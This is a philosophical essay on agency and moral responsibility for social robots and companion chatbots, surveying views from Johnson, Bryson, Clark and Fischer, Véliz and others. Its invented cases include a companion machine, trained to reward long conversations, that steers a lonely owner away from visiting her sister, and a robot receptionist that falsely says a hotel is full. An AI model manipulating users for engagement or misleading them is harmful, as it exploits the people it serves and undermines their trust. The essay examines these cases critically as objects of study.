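# Attributing agency and responsibility to social robots and emotionally responsive machines

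## What agency and responsibility mean for a robot that talks to people

A social robot is a robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. A companion machine is a robot or chatbot meant to keep a person company over time. When either kind of machine refuses a request or gives someone bad advice, people readily say that it chose to. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true, and about whether the machine can deserve blame, or only the people who build and run it.

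Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, report that researchers usually use "robot" to mean an embodied machine that takes in information through sensors and responds through moving parts to perform a task. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description. A social robot must also engage with people interpersonally, but it need not look human. Paro, which some people find soothing to hold, is shaped like a baby seal. Designers of social robots draw on anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. Chatbots, which have no body, trigger the same tendency just by talking.

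### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented, will serve as tests for every position in the debate.

Late one night, a man without a booking asks a hotel's robot receptionist for a room. One room is empty, but the hotel's operator reserves the last room for members of its loyalty scheme, and the man is not a member. The robot tells him the hotel is full, and he leaves.

A woman who lives alone tells her companion machine that she might visit her sister on Saturday. The machine reminds her how tired she was after the last visit and suggests that they finish the story they have been reading together. She stays at home. Its manufacturer trained it with rewards for long conversations, and a conversation ends when the owner goes out.

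Someone at the hotel decided that non-members should not get the last room, but no one at the companion's manufacturer decided that this woman, or anyone else, should see less of her sister.

### How the machines come by their preferences

A machine has a designed preference when its makers have given it a lasting tendency to choose one thing over another. They can do this by writing rules, giving rewards in training, or training a language model to maintain a character.

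A programmer gave the robot receptionist a rule along these lines: if one room remains and the guest has no membership number, reply that there are no rooms. The preference for members comes entirely from one line of code that an engineer can read, and the hotel could end it by deleting that line.

In reward training, by contrast, the system tries out many replies, and each conversation receives a score. Suppose the score R is the length of the conversation in minutes. After each round, an algorithm slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the kinds of reply that preceded high scores more likely, and the average of R rises. R contains no information about sisters or visits. But if owners who go out tend to end their conversations early, replies that keep them in will score better, and the training will strengthen whatever produces such replies. The makers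 chose the score, but they may learn only afterwards what behaviour it led to.

A language model is a program that first learns, from a large body of text, to predict which words come next. To give it a character, developers can write a standing description (a warm friend who remembers everything and loves stories) and place it before every conversation. They can also train the model further on sample dialogues in which one speaker stays in character, or reward the replies that fit the part best. The companion in the example has this sort of character, and its training also rewarded long conversations. Nyholm and colleagues describe such models as computing the words most likely to come next after a prompt. That description fits the first stage of training fairly well but leaves out the later stages, which shift the model towards whatever its trainers rewarded.

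Both machines are also emotionally responsive, meaning that they adjust what they say or do when they detect signs of emotion. The term does not imply that they feel anything. In a common design, people label recordings of faces and voices with emotions, and engineers train a program on these examples until it can score new ones. The program might score the guest's voice 0.8 for anger and 0.1 for sadness, and another part of the system then picks a suitable manner, such as a lower voice and an apologetic tilt of the head. A chatbot may have no separate detector, since a phrase like "I'm worn out" already changes which words the model is likely to produce. Both designs rely on signs of emotion, so an angry man with a calm voice may get a low score for anger.

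At the hotel, the detector doesn't affect the decision about the room. The rule gives the same answer however much the receptionist softens its voice. In the companion, detecting cues and choosing a reply are mixed together, because a reply can use the woman's hesitation about the trip to keep her talking.

### Degrees of agency

An agent is a being with the capacity to act, but philosophers differ widely on what counts as acting. The most basic form is goal-directed behaviour, such as a bacterium swimming towards food. Philosophers dispute whether machines can have even this minimal agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an account by Barandiaran and colleagues on which it requires an organism to continually keep itself alive through its metabolism, which bacteria do but robots don't. In a looser, everyday sense of the word, a vacuum cleaner that steers round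 the furniture until it has covered the floor is already a simple agent.

Intentional agency requires more. On the standard theory, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, an agent acts intentionally when states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its action and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who intentionally turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. If the receptionist has intentions at all, turning the man away may have been intentional under the description "keeping the last room for members" but not under the description "leaving someone in the street".

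The most demanding kind of agency includes reflection on one's own desires and values. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their desires, and some philosophers have since made that kind of reflection a test of whether a choice is the agent's own. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) includes critical reflection on values in a long table of capacities that philosophers have suggested moral agency needs, alongside emotions, empathy, moral reasoning, self-control and weakness of will. Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate it with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. The story is believable about a man, but they ask whether anyone can even imagine a similar change in a robot, such as one that got bored with factory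 work and took up mathematics. The receptionist plainly has no such capacity. The companion could talk fluently about having changed its values without having done so.

Daniel Dennett argued that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing, such as a machine, when doing so helps us predict its behaviour successfully. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance. It involves working out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicting that it will act accordingly.

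If we say that the receptionist robot "wants to keep the room for members and believes that he is not one", we can predict that it will refuse him, and that it would offer him the room if he produced a membership number. Anyone who has read the robot's rule can predict the same without mentioning wants. The companion robot has no rule to read, and "it wants to keep her talking" may be the best short guide to its behaviour that even its makers have.

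Realists about the mind object that successful prediction is not enough for a system to have beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a system has beliefs only if it contains internal states that really represent the world, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems do. People's readiness to adopt the intentional stance is weak evidence of such states, since people see purposes even in moving geometric shapes. Dennett himself did not think that the stance was enough to make a system responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), he counted many computers of the 1990s as intentional systems but held that responsibility requires higher-order states, such as beliefs about one's beliefs. His example of a machine that would qualify was HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space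 Odyssey*.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The word "autonomous" causes much confusion here because engineers and moral philosophers use it differently. Engineering autonomy is the ability to sense, learn and act without continuous outside control. Personal autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values. Hakli and Mäkelä adopt Gerald Dworkin's definition of personal autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and desires, and either to identify with them or to change them in light of higher-order values.

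The companion has plenty of engineering autonomy. It runs for months with no one at the controls, handles remarks that nobody foresaw, and may adapt to its owner. None of this shows that it governs itself in Dworkin's sense, which would require it to be able to ask whether keeping its owner talking is worth wanting, and to want something else if the answer were no. Conversely, a person who can do little without constant physical help has little engineering autonomy, but she may still govern herself in Dworkin's sense, by values she has thought through.

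Both kinds come in degrees. An adult is usually more autonomous than a child, and pressure or addiction can make anyone less autonomous, so the question of whether a machine is autonomous need not have a yes-or-no answer.

### Kinds of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is one that can be wronged. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient. The man at the reception desk is certainly a patient, and the dispute is over whether the robot across from him is an agent. Whether a robot could also be a patient is a separate question, since showing that it can be wronged would not show that it can do wrong.

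Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to assign. The receptionist's words, the operator's policy and the programmer's code all helped cause the man to leave. Moral responsibility, the kind that makes praise or blame fitting, requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may well not be to blame for it. A young child can also cause harm without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

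Legal responsibility is liability under the law of a particular place, and either it or moral responsibility can exist without the other. Strict liability can make a firm pay for a defective product when nobody there was at fault, and a hotel may treat a guest badly without breaking any law. Nyholm and colleagues borrow a case from Yorick Wilks in which a care robot gives an elderly woman wrong advice about what to wear and she falls ill. The company responds to a complaint by citing small print under which it accepts no blame and customers use the robot at their own risk. The companion's maker might have similar terms. They could affect whether the woman can claim money from the company, but they don't determine whether anyone wronged her.

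In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argued that everyday practice contains three conceptions of moral responsibility. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses who the agent is. An agent is answerable for an act when others can ask for the reasons behind it. An agent is accountable when others can fittingly blame or sanction it. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the three kinds of assessment evaluate character, judgment and regard for others, respectively, and someone may be responsible in one sense but not another.

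The companion shows why the division is useful. It would discourage later outings too, so there is some case for saying that the act expresses a settled trait. If asked why it advised against the trip, it will give an answer, probably a kind one about the owner's health. But its training rewarded long conversations, and the answer may leave that out, so its answerability is doubtful even though it can always reply. As for accountability, the owner may well resent the companion, but it is hard to say what she could demand of it. Its makers can retrain it, but P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay put resentment and gratitude at the centre of the subject, regarded treating someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained" as the alternative to holding him responsible.

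Not everyone accepts that responsibility has three senses. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) replied to Shoemaker by defending a unified account. Attributionists likewise hold that an agent can be held accountable for any act that is attributable to it in the right way. On their view, a companion that really had a bad character could still be blamed even if others had given it that character.

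Strawson's work also supports a distinction between what Gary Watson calls excuses and exemptions. Suppose the hotel's database had wrongly listed every room as taken. A human clerk who relied on it and said "we are full" would have an excuse, because he is the sort of being one can blame but he showed no ill will. An exempt agent is not open to blame at all, because no one can reasonably demand better of it. Someone who says "it's only a robot" is claiming an exemption for the robot.

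### Control and knowledge

Philosophers traditionally name two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient. The control condition asks whether the agent had enough freedom or control in acting, and the knowledge condition asks whether it was aware enough of what it was doing. (Some writers get three conditions by listing a causal connection to the outcome separately.)

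Nobody forced the companion's reply the way a threat forces a clerk to open the safe. It would also have replied differently to different remarks, and might have urged the woman to go if she had said her sister was ill. But its training determined which remarks would change its reply and how, and it had no control over that training. Several of the positions below disagree mainly about how much that matters.

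The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, so that she falls and breaks an arm. It seems that John is to blame only if he is aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. If he thought the button was a light switch, he didn't know what he was doing, so he would not be to blame unless the mistake was his own fault.

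If the robot receptionist takes John's place, its records show one empty room, so in some sense it has the information that its statement is false, but a database entry may not amount to awareness. Philosophers disagree about what awareness requires even in people. Some require a conscious thought at the moment of acting, while others accept a dormant belief. On moral significance, some would require the robot to believe that misleading the man is wrong. Others would require only that it register the features that make it wrong, such as his having nowhere to sleep. The robot's rule doesn't refer to where he will sleep or to the consequences of misleading him. The robot may have had an alternative in the thin sense that it could have produced other sentences, such as an offer to ring another hotel, but the rule gave it no occasion to consider one.

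The same questions apply to the people involved, and are often easier to answer for them. The companion's makers could not have foreseen how this woman's Saturday would go. Some philosophers think that blaming someone for a consequence requires that they had a belief about that specific kind of event, while others think it is enough that they foresaw harm of a more general sort. On the more general standard, whether the makers are to blame depends on whether they could reasonably have expected that rewarding the machine for long conversations would lead it to keep people at home.

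### The positions

Some philosophers hold that the people behind a robot are the real agents, and that the hotel's operator turned the man away, using the receptionist to do it. Others hold that responsibility requires consciousness and feeling, which they think machines lack. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might have every capacity in their table and still not be responsible, because engineers gave it those capacities and the values that go with them. Their opponents reply that a designed agent can make choices of its own if it stands in the right relation to its desires or reasons, whoever put them there. The remaining position is based on a machine's conduct and the role it fills among people, and requires no inner life behind them.

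## The view that the people behind the robot are the real agents

The simplest answer to who turned the man away is that the hotel did, using a robot. Some defenders of this answer argue that only the people behind a machine can be responsible for what it does. Separate research in psychology suggests that people who talk to a robot already look for a person in charge of it. Either claim could be right without the other, since people may be mistaken about robots.

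### Machines that carry their makers' intentions

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She thought the debate had pushed people into either calling computers moral agents or leaving them out of morality altogether, and she rejected both.

Johnson starts from a version of the standard theory of action that sets five conditions: the agent has an internal state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act"; the agent does something outwardly; the internal state causes the outward event; the event has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. She grants that computers meet the last four. The receptionist's program makes its loudspeaker produce a sentence, and the sentence sends a man back into the street. But she holds that computers have no mental states. Even if we stretched the term to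 cover what goes on inside them, she argues, they would still have no intending to act, because that comes from an agent's freedom. In her example, two men have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary and a gun within reach. Only one of them picks it up, and he differs from the other in having freely formed the intention.

Some machines are unpredictable too. A neural network, for example, can learn to do things that its programmers never foresaw. Johnson admits that human freedom is mysterious, and replies that we cannot know whether a machine's unpredictability is like it in the respect that matters morally. But then we also cannot know that machines lack the relevant freedom, so her reply does not establish her conclusion that they can never be moral agents by themselves. Many philosophers also deny that freedom has anything to do with unpredictability, and they would reject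 unpredictability as a test.

Johnson's positive account can hold without the argument about freedom. A designer makes a computer system "poised" to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and it stays poised when the designer is no longer there. A user then sets it going for some purpose. So whatever a computer does involves the designer's intentions, the directedness built into the system, and the user's intentions. She thinks that moral criticism can apply to any of them.

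Johnson illustrates this with a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child. She says it would still be a mistake to treat the explosion like a rockfall, because someone designed the mine to explode under pressure and someone chose the field. She says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants malicious code in them and learns which methods work best. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks this shows only that they did something risky, since the program learns the way its designer programmed it to.

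The receptionist fits this account easily, since its rule does just what the operator wanted. The companion is harder to fit. The woman counts as a user because she switches it on for her own purposes, but with regard to the visit to her sister she is more like the child in the field. A landmine, moreover, does exactly what its designer made it to do, though to a victim nobody chose, whereas none of the companion's makers had in mind that it would prolong conversation by suggesting she put off a visit. Johnson can hold the makers responsible for taking a risk, but it is less clear that the suggestion was their act. Her description of designer, artefact and user as having "acted as one" does not distinguish between taking the risk and making the suggestion.

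### Robots as tools

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, reached a similar conclusion from more practical premises. While working on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, she was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her it would be unethical to unplug it, even though it did not work at all. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she thought a robot could be a servant without being a person. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, explained that she had assumed that no human may be a slave, and had thought the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. She added that owning modified human clones, like those in *Blade Runner*, would be wrong.

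Bryson's main premise is that people determine a robot's goals, either by writing them or by choosing how the robot will acquire them. She grants that an autonomous robot has its own motivational structure, but says someone chose the motivations. Responsibility therefore works as it does for any other tool, where damage is ordinarily the fault of the operator, or of the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. She sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun when no one expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher.

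She also worries about what organisations gain when people stop expecting a person to be responsible. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, no one is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway company saves a salary and lowers the standard of service it answers for, from what a reasonable person could do to what a machine can do. The man at the hotel is in a similar position, because a night clerk might have rung another hotel for him.

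Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, similarly complains that the more people humanise current AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, extends the point to the law. She writes that no one can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that if anything firms can manufacture and quickly copy bore responsibility, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". A company could presumably make as many robots that bear legal responsibility as it liked and let them take the blame.

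These are reasons to think that blaming robots would do harm, but they don't show that no robot is an agent, since a true belief can have bad effects. Bryson answers this objection in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* by arguing that societies can't discover the moral status of AI, because they construct both their machines and their ethics. They have to decide what place AI should have, and she thinks they should decide not to build AI to which they would owe anything. Anyone who believes there is a fact about whether a machine's choices are its own will find this answer unsatisfying.

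Bryson allows that emotional attachment to a robot may sometimes be good for someone, and cites evidence that isolated elderly people are healthier with companions such as dogs. But she thinks a robot should serve its owner's goals so fully that the owner could regard it as an extension of herself. The woman's companion fails that standard, because its training served the manufacturer's goal of long conversations. Oddly, the ordinary rule about tools seems to make the woman responsible for a machine that works against her, since she is the operator and nothing has malfunctioned. It would fit the rest of Bryson's argument better to say that the manufacturer sold her a robot that serves someone else's goals.

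### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, start from the puzzle that people greet robots and feel sorry for them even though they know robots are machines. In one example, three Danes meet a robot called Smooth, which offers them a toast in English. One of them, called Beth in the paper, lifts her glass and says "Cheers" back, although the robot has no arms to lift a glass. Then she turns to a friend and talks in Danish as if the robot weren't there, which would be very rude if the robot were a person.

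Clark and Fischer explain this by comparing robots with statues, plays and puppets. A visitor to Florence can point at Michelangelo's *David* and truthfully call it marble from Carrara, a statue, or David preparing to kill Goliath. Clark and Fischer call the raw marble the base scene, the statue the depiction proper, and the young man about to fight the scene depicted. Viewers connect these part by part. For example, one piece of marble is the statue's hand, which stands for a living man's hand. Viewers also know which features to ignore, so they don't conclude from pigeon droppings on the statue that David was dirty.

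At the hotel, the base is a machine made of plastic, motors and a loudspeaker. The guest treats some of its features, such as the voice and the turning head, as a depiction and ignores others, such as the power cable. From these he imagines a polite night clerk and talks to him. He imagines the clerk in the lobby with him, as people do with a ventriloquist's dummy, whereas a theatre audience imagines Hamlet in medieval Denmark. What an imagined character does there can have real results. Someone who plays football with a robot kicks a real ball, and if the guest believes the imagined clerk, he really does go without a bed.

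Not everyone responds to robots socially. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which members of the public typed messages to a robot receptionist at the entrance to a university building. About half began with a greeting, and these people were also more polite and more willing to make small talk. The rest treated the robot more like an information kiosk. In other studies, the share of people who returned a robot's greeting ranged from 40%, for a robotic wheelchair, to 97%. This variation counts against the older "media equation" theory, according to which people respond to machines socially, automatically and without being aware of it.

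### Robovie

Some of Clark and Fischer's evidence comes from *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), in which 90 participants aged 9, 12 or 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. According to Live Science's *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids*, two technicians controlled the robot from another room, and the researchers led the children to believe it was acting by itself. They also had it complain of unfair treatment when someone told it to go into a closet at the end.

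Clark and Fischer report that in the interviews afterwards, 60% of the participants said Robovie had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. At least 49% must therefore have said both. When asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit themselves. One of them described it as "half living, half not".

Clark and Fischer think the trouble arises because the name "Robovie" can refer to the machine, to the machine as a depiction, or to the character. A question about feelings makes sense for the character and one about selling for the machine. A participant who says yes to both has simply switched from one to the other, as Beth did when she turned to her friend.

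That would explain the answers, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Dogs have feelings and can be sold, so a child who thought of Robovie as something like a dog could say yes to both questions and mean the same thing by "Robovie" each time. Clark and Fischer compare the answers only with what someone would say who took Robovie for a human or an artefact. It also isn't obvious that the children were pretending when they said Robovie had feelings, since the researchers had misled them about who was controlling it. Still, there were people behind the robot in this experiment, and Robovie's protest about the closet was the researchers' doing.

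### Acting on someone else's authority

Besides an imagined character, a depiction involves recipients, who watch it or interact with it, and authorities, who are responsible for it. A theatre audience judges Shakespeare for the script, the actors for their acting and the company for the staging. A robot's authorities are its designers, makers and owners.

Clark and Fischer add that people understand most social robots as "rep-agents", agents who act on the authority of someone else, the principal. If Susan, a server at Goldberg's Bakery, insults a customer, the customer would blame her but hold the bakery legally responsible. Off duty, she is a "self-agent", who acts on her own authority and is fully responsible for what she does. If a robot maths tutor makes mistakes, a pupil may likewise blame the tutor but hold the school or the robotics company responsible.

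So the man may be cross with the clerk he imagines, but if he finds out about the empty room, he will complain to the hotel, which is the clerk's principal. However, he may not know where to complain, because a robot's controls are out of sight, whereas a ventriloquist sits beside the dummy. Clark and Fischer concede that some users may have no idea who is responsible for a robot.

Their account concerns what people assume. Johnson and Bryson offer the kind of further argument needed to conclude that the hotel is in fact responsible and the robot is not, namely that the robot was not itself an agent.

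Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, objected to comparing social robots with employees. In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a hotel booking agent on a phone call broke off to reminisce with Clark about high school. Carroll pointed out that she could do this because she chooses if and when to present herself as a booking agent, whereas a social robot never acts on its own authority, however convincingly it appears to.

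A human clerk at the reception desk with the same instructions could quietly tell the man that there was a room, or refuse to say that the hotel was full. If she said it anyway, some of the blame would be hers. The robot cannot step outside its role to refuse. Carroll's objection therefore weakens the analogy with Susan but supports the wider view that the people behind the robot are the real agents, because there is no employee at the desk to share the hotel's blame.

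In *On depicting social agents*, their response to the commentaries, Clark and Fischer (2023) said that each person has a lasting individual role and social roles that change with the situation. Susan is still Susan when she is serving customers or riding a bus. They said that robots could in principle have several social roles too, though the ones they knew of had only one. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a robot that worked as a receptionist by night and a tutor by day would have two roles, but there would still be no one who could step out of either.

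In *Who's there?*, Healey, Howes and colleagues criticised the comparison from the opposite direction, arguing that people also have limited social competence and that all social interaction involves depicting social roles. If they are right, depicting a clerk can't disqualify a robot as an agent, since the human clerk is depicting one too.

### Real agents and realistic ones

Several commentators, including Eng, Chi and Gray, maintained that people see robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer replied that anything "seen as" a real agent cannot be one, just as a "realistic" tree is not a real tree. At best, this reply describes how people usually use the words, and it doesn't settle what they believe when they talk to a robot. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, which excludes robots regardless of what they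 can do.

Clark and Fischer make a stronger case about emotions. People can have real feelings about something they know is pretence, though some commentators had cited real feelings about robots as if they refuted the idea of pretence. In an experiment that Clark and Fischer describe, 150 women watched a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, and about 20% of them cried over a funeral they knew was acted. So pity for a robot doesn't prove that anyone takes it for a real agent. It doesn't prove that they are pretending either, since people who sincerely believed that a robot was suffering would pity it too. Owners of the robot dog Aibo provide better evidence. In an online forum, some of them described it as a pal or part of the family, yet 75% of the postings contained words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy". These owners evidently kept both the character and the machine in mind, but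 someone meeting a robot for the first time may not.

Malle and Zhao raised a different worry, about future robots. As Clark and Fischer quote them, they agreed that current robots are largely "a pretense, a fiction", but expected later ones to direct their own learning, devise their own programs and perform the actions that today's robots only depict. Clark and Fischer answered that such predictions have a poor record. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested in about 1970 that people would be able to talk with computers in 10 to 20 years, and Clark and Fischer wrote that fifty years later there was still no such computer. That example is now out of date, since people can talk with chatbots.

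Clark and Fischer also said that robots, however humanlike they become, will always be artefacts intended to depict humanlike agents, and that presenting them as anything else would be deceptive. That may be so, but a thing can depict an agent and also be one. Laurence Olivier was still an agent when he played Hamlet, and stage acting is on their own list of depictions.

### Who is speaking in a companion chatbot

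A puppeteer supplies a puppet's lines, but no one wrote the companion's suggestion that the woman stay in and finish the story. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, and of its replies as what such a character would plausibly say next. On this view, if the companion says it would miss the woman, it is playing a character who would miss her, and its statement doesn't show whether anything really would.

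They compare this with a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model need not settle on one to give consistent answers. If the player regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, it can keep many versions of a character open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

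This makes it harder to say which thing would be the agent, if anything in the companion is one. The model may be talking to thousands of owners at once, as a different friend to each. The friend could also outlast the model. If the manufacturer replaced the model overnight but kept the character's description and the stored memories, the woman might well greet it in the morning as the same companion. The advice about Saturday, though, came up in one conversation, and if the model had generated its reply again, the same friend might have told her to go.

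The tendency to keep owners talking belongs most naturally to the model, because rewarding long conversations changed it. But the woman has never thought about the model. If she is angry, she is angry with the friend, whose description mentions warmth and stories but not keeping her at home. This mismatch can support the view that the people behind the machine are the real agents, because the manufacturer both trained the model and wrote the description. The case is more complicated if one firm trained the model, another sells the companion and the owner wrote the description herself. There would then be several authorities, as in a theatre, including the woman.

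However, the fact that the model is playing a role doesn't show that its makers are the real agents. An actor has aims that carry over from one part to the next. Training has given the model a tendency that may also carry over from one friend it plays to another, and the comparison with acting can't settle whether that tendency amounts to an aim of the model's own.

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of engagement with fiction and asks who is responsible when they lead to harm. It holds the companies morally responsible because they keep some control over a chatbot after its release and can monitor how people use it, even if they can't control its outputs perfectly. A novelist can do neither with a copy that someone has already bought. The companion's manufacturer could learn from its records that owners were cancelling visits and then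 change what it rewards in training. No one there had initially decided that the woman should see less of her sister, but the manufacturer would be making a decision if it learned what was happening and left the training unchanged.

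## The view that machines lack the consciousness and feeling that responsibility needs

Someone could exempt the robot receptionist from blame without mentioning its designers at all, on the grounds that nothing in it is aware of the man or feels anything about turning him away. Hakli and Mäkelä note that many arguments against robot responsibility share a form. The critic picks a capacity, X, and argues as follows:

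1. Nothing can be morally responsible unless it has X.
2. Robots do not have X.
3. So robots cannot be morally responsible.

If responsibility requires a certain property and machines lack it, then machines cannot be responsible. The property is often said to be consciousness or some kind of feeling, but philosophers disagree about which kind, and Shepherd (2020) observed that debate had not settled what it is about consciousness that seems so important for moral responsibility.

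### What an emotionally responsive machine adds

The receptionist and the companion both respond to emotions. How close this comes to the consciousness and feeling they are said to lack depends on what we mean by having an emotion.

A machine detects an emotion when it picks out signs of it in someone, as the receptionist does when it scores the man's voice for anger. It expresses an emotion when it produces such signs itself, for instance by tilting its head apologetically. A machine can do one without the other, like a program that only flags angry callers or a doll that only cries.

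A machine may also be in a state that works like an emotion. Fear makes a person notice threats, stop what she is doing and avoid the place afterwards. A robot could have an internal variable that rises near a staircase, interrupts its task and makes it take another route the next day. But there is also something it is like to feel afraid, and the variable might have all these effects without the robot experiencing anything.

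The receptionist only detects and expresses emotions. Sounding apologetic doesn't make it more likely to help the man, whereas a clerk who felt sorry for him would be more inclined to help. Training may have given the companion internal states that influence its replies the way attachment influences a friend's. Whether current models have such states is an empirical question, and finding them would not show that the companion feels attached to anyone.

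### Consciousness

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, asked whether moral agency requires consciousness. On Himma's account, a moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, so it must meet versions of the control and knowledge conditions. An agent does not freely choose an act that something outside it directly causes, as when someone injects a person with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

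Himma concedes that these conditions do not mention consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to believe that both presuppose it. He adds that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. On this view, a machine must have real feelings, so neither the receptionist nor the companion could qualify by getting better at detecting or expressing emotions.

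The receptionist fails the knowledge condition anyway, since its rule contains nothing about right and wrong. The companion could apparently meet much of it. If someone asked it whether one may set fire to a person, it would say no and explain why. Himma could deny that it understands its own answer, but he would then need a reason to think that understanding requires consciousness, and his point about pride and shame does not provide one. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent that feels nothing could still deserve praise, even if some kinds of praise would be out of place because they aim to make the agent happy.

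### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Philosophers usually use zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical body. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, instead imagined zombies that give to charity, insult people and betray their friends, but never feel empathy or guilt. They could do harm, as a hurricane can, but she concluded that we cannot coherently conceive of them as moral agents. In her view, algorithms are something like these zombies, because they take over decisions from people and feel nothing.

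She argues that moral agency requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and an agent's reasons are things that matter to it. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. Algorithms cannot feel, so they cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. Because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them, she says the person's struggle is an instruction to it rather than a reason. Similarly, if a zombie that has never felt pain moved off someone's foot when told it was hurting them, she says it is unclear that it would be responding to that person's reason. She thinks a machine's "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

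At the hotel, the list does not even include the fact that the man has nowhere to sleep. The companion's makers could have given some weight in training to the owner's wellbeing as well as to long conversations. The companion might then have encouraged her to go, but Véliz would still deny that her wellbeing mattered to it.

Véliz also argues that no reason could convince an algorithm to change its programmed goal. She gives the example of software that helps for-profit colleges in the United States target advertising at poor and vulnerable people, and which cannot decide to leave for a more ethical job. This claim is separate from the one about sentience, because a machine might revise its goals without feeling anything, and an animal can feel pain even if it cannot revise its goals.

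The claim about sentience assumes that something that cannot feel cannot care. Véliz follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without passions. However, as Semler points out, the popular modern version of Hume's view defines a desire by what it does in combination with beliefs, not by how it feels. By that definition, a zombie that reliably tried to relieve people's pain would want to relieve it. Véliz could reply that caring involves more than wanting in this sense, but she would then need to explain why responsibility requires more than such wanting.

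### Feelings and the meaning of "wrong"

Raffaele Rodogno bases a different explanation of why feeling matters on neo-sentimentalism, which holds, roughly, that judging an act wrong means judging that emotions such as guilt or resentment would be appropriate responses to it. As Hakli and Mäkelä summarise his argument, a grasp of morality therefore requires both the capacity for feelings and an understanding of when they are appropriate. Moral agents need that grasp, which current robots lack.

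A toddler who is furious about bedtime has the feelings but not yet the understanding, and the companion is more or less the reverse. It could accurately say that someone who talks a lonely friend out of seeing her sister ought to feel guilty, but on Rodogno's view it would not fully know what it was saying.

Rodogno supports this with an analogy, which Semler reports. A blind woman has a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. Semler replies that denying her the concept of red is too strict, and that she can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why. This seems right about colours. But the connection with moods is a minor part of the concept of red, while for a neo-sentimentalist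 the connection with guilt and resentment is central to the concept of wrongness. Rodogno's argument therefore depends on neo-sentimentalism, and someone who thinks that wrongness is a matter of breaking principles any rational being could work out has no reason to accept it.

### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and whether the weapon itself could be. He reasoned that a responsible agent is an appropriate target of blame and therefore of punishment, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing it. He assumed that, on the most plausible accounts of punishment, the person punished should suffer. On this reasoning, a machine that cannot suffer cannot be responsible.

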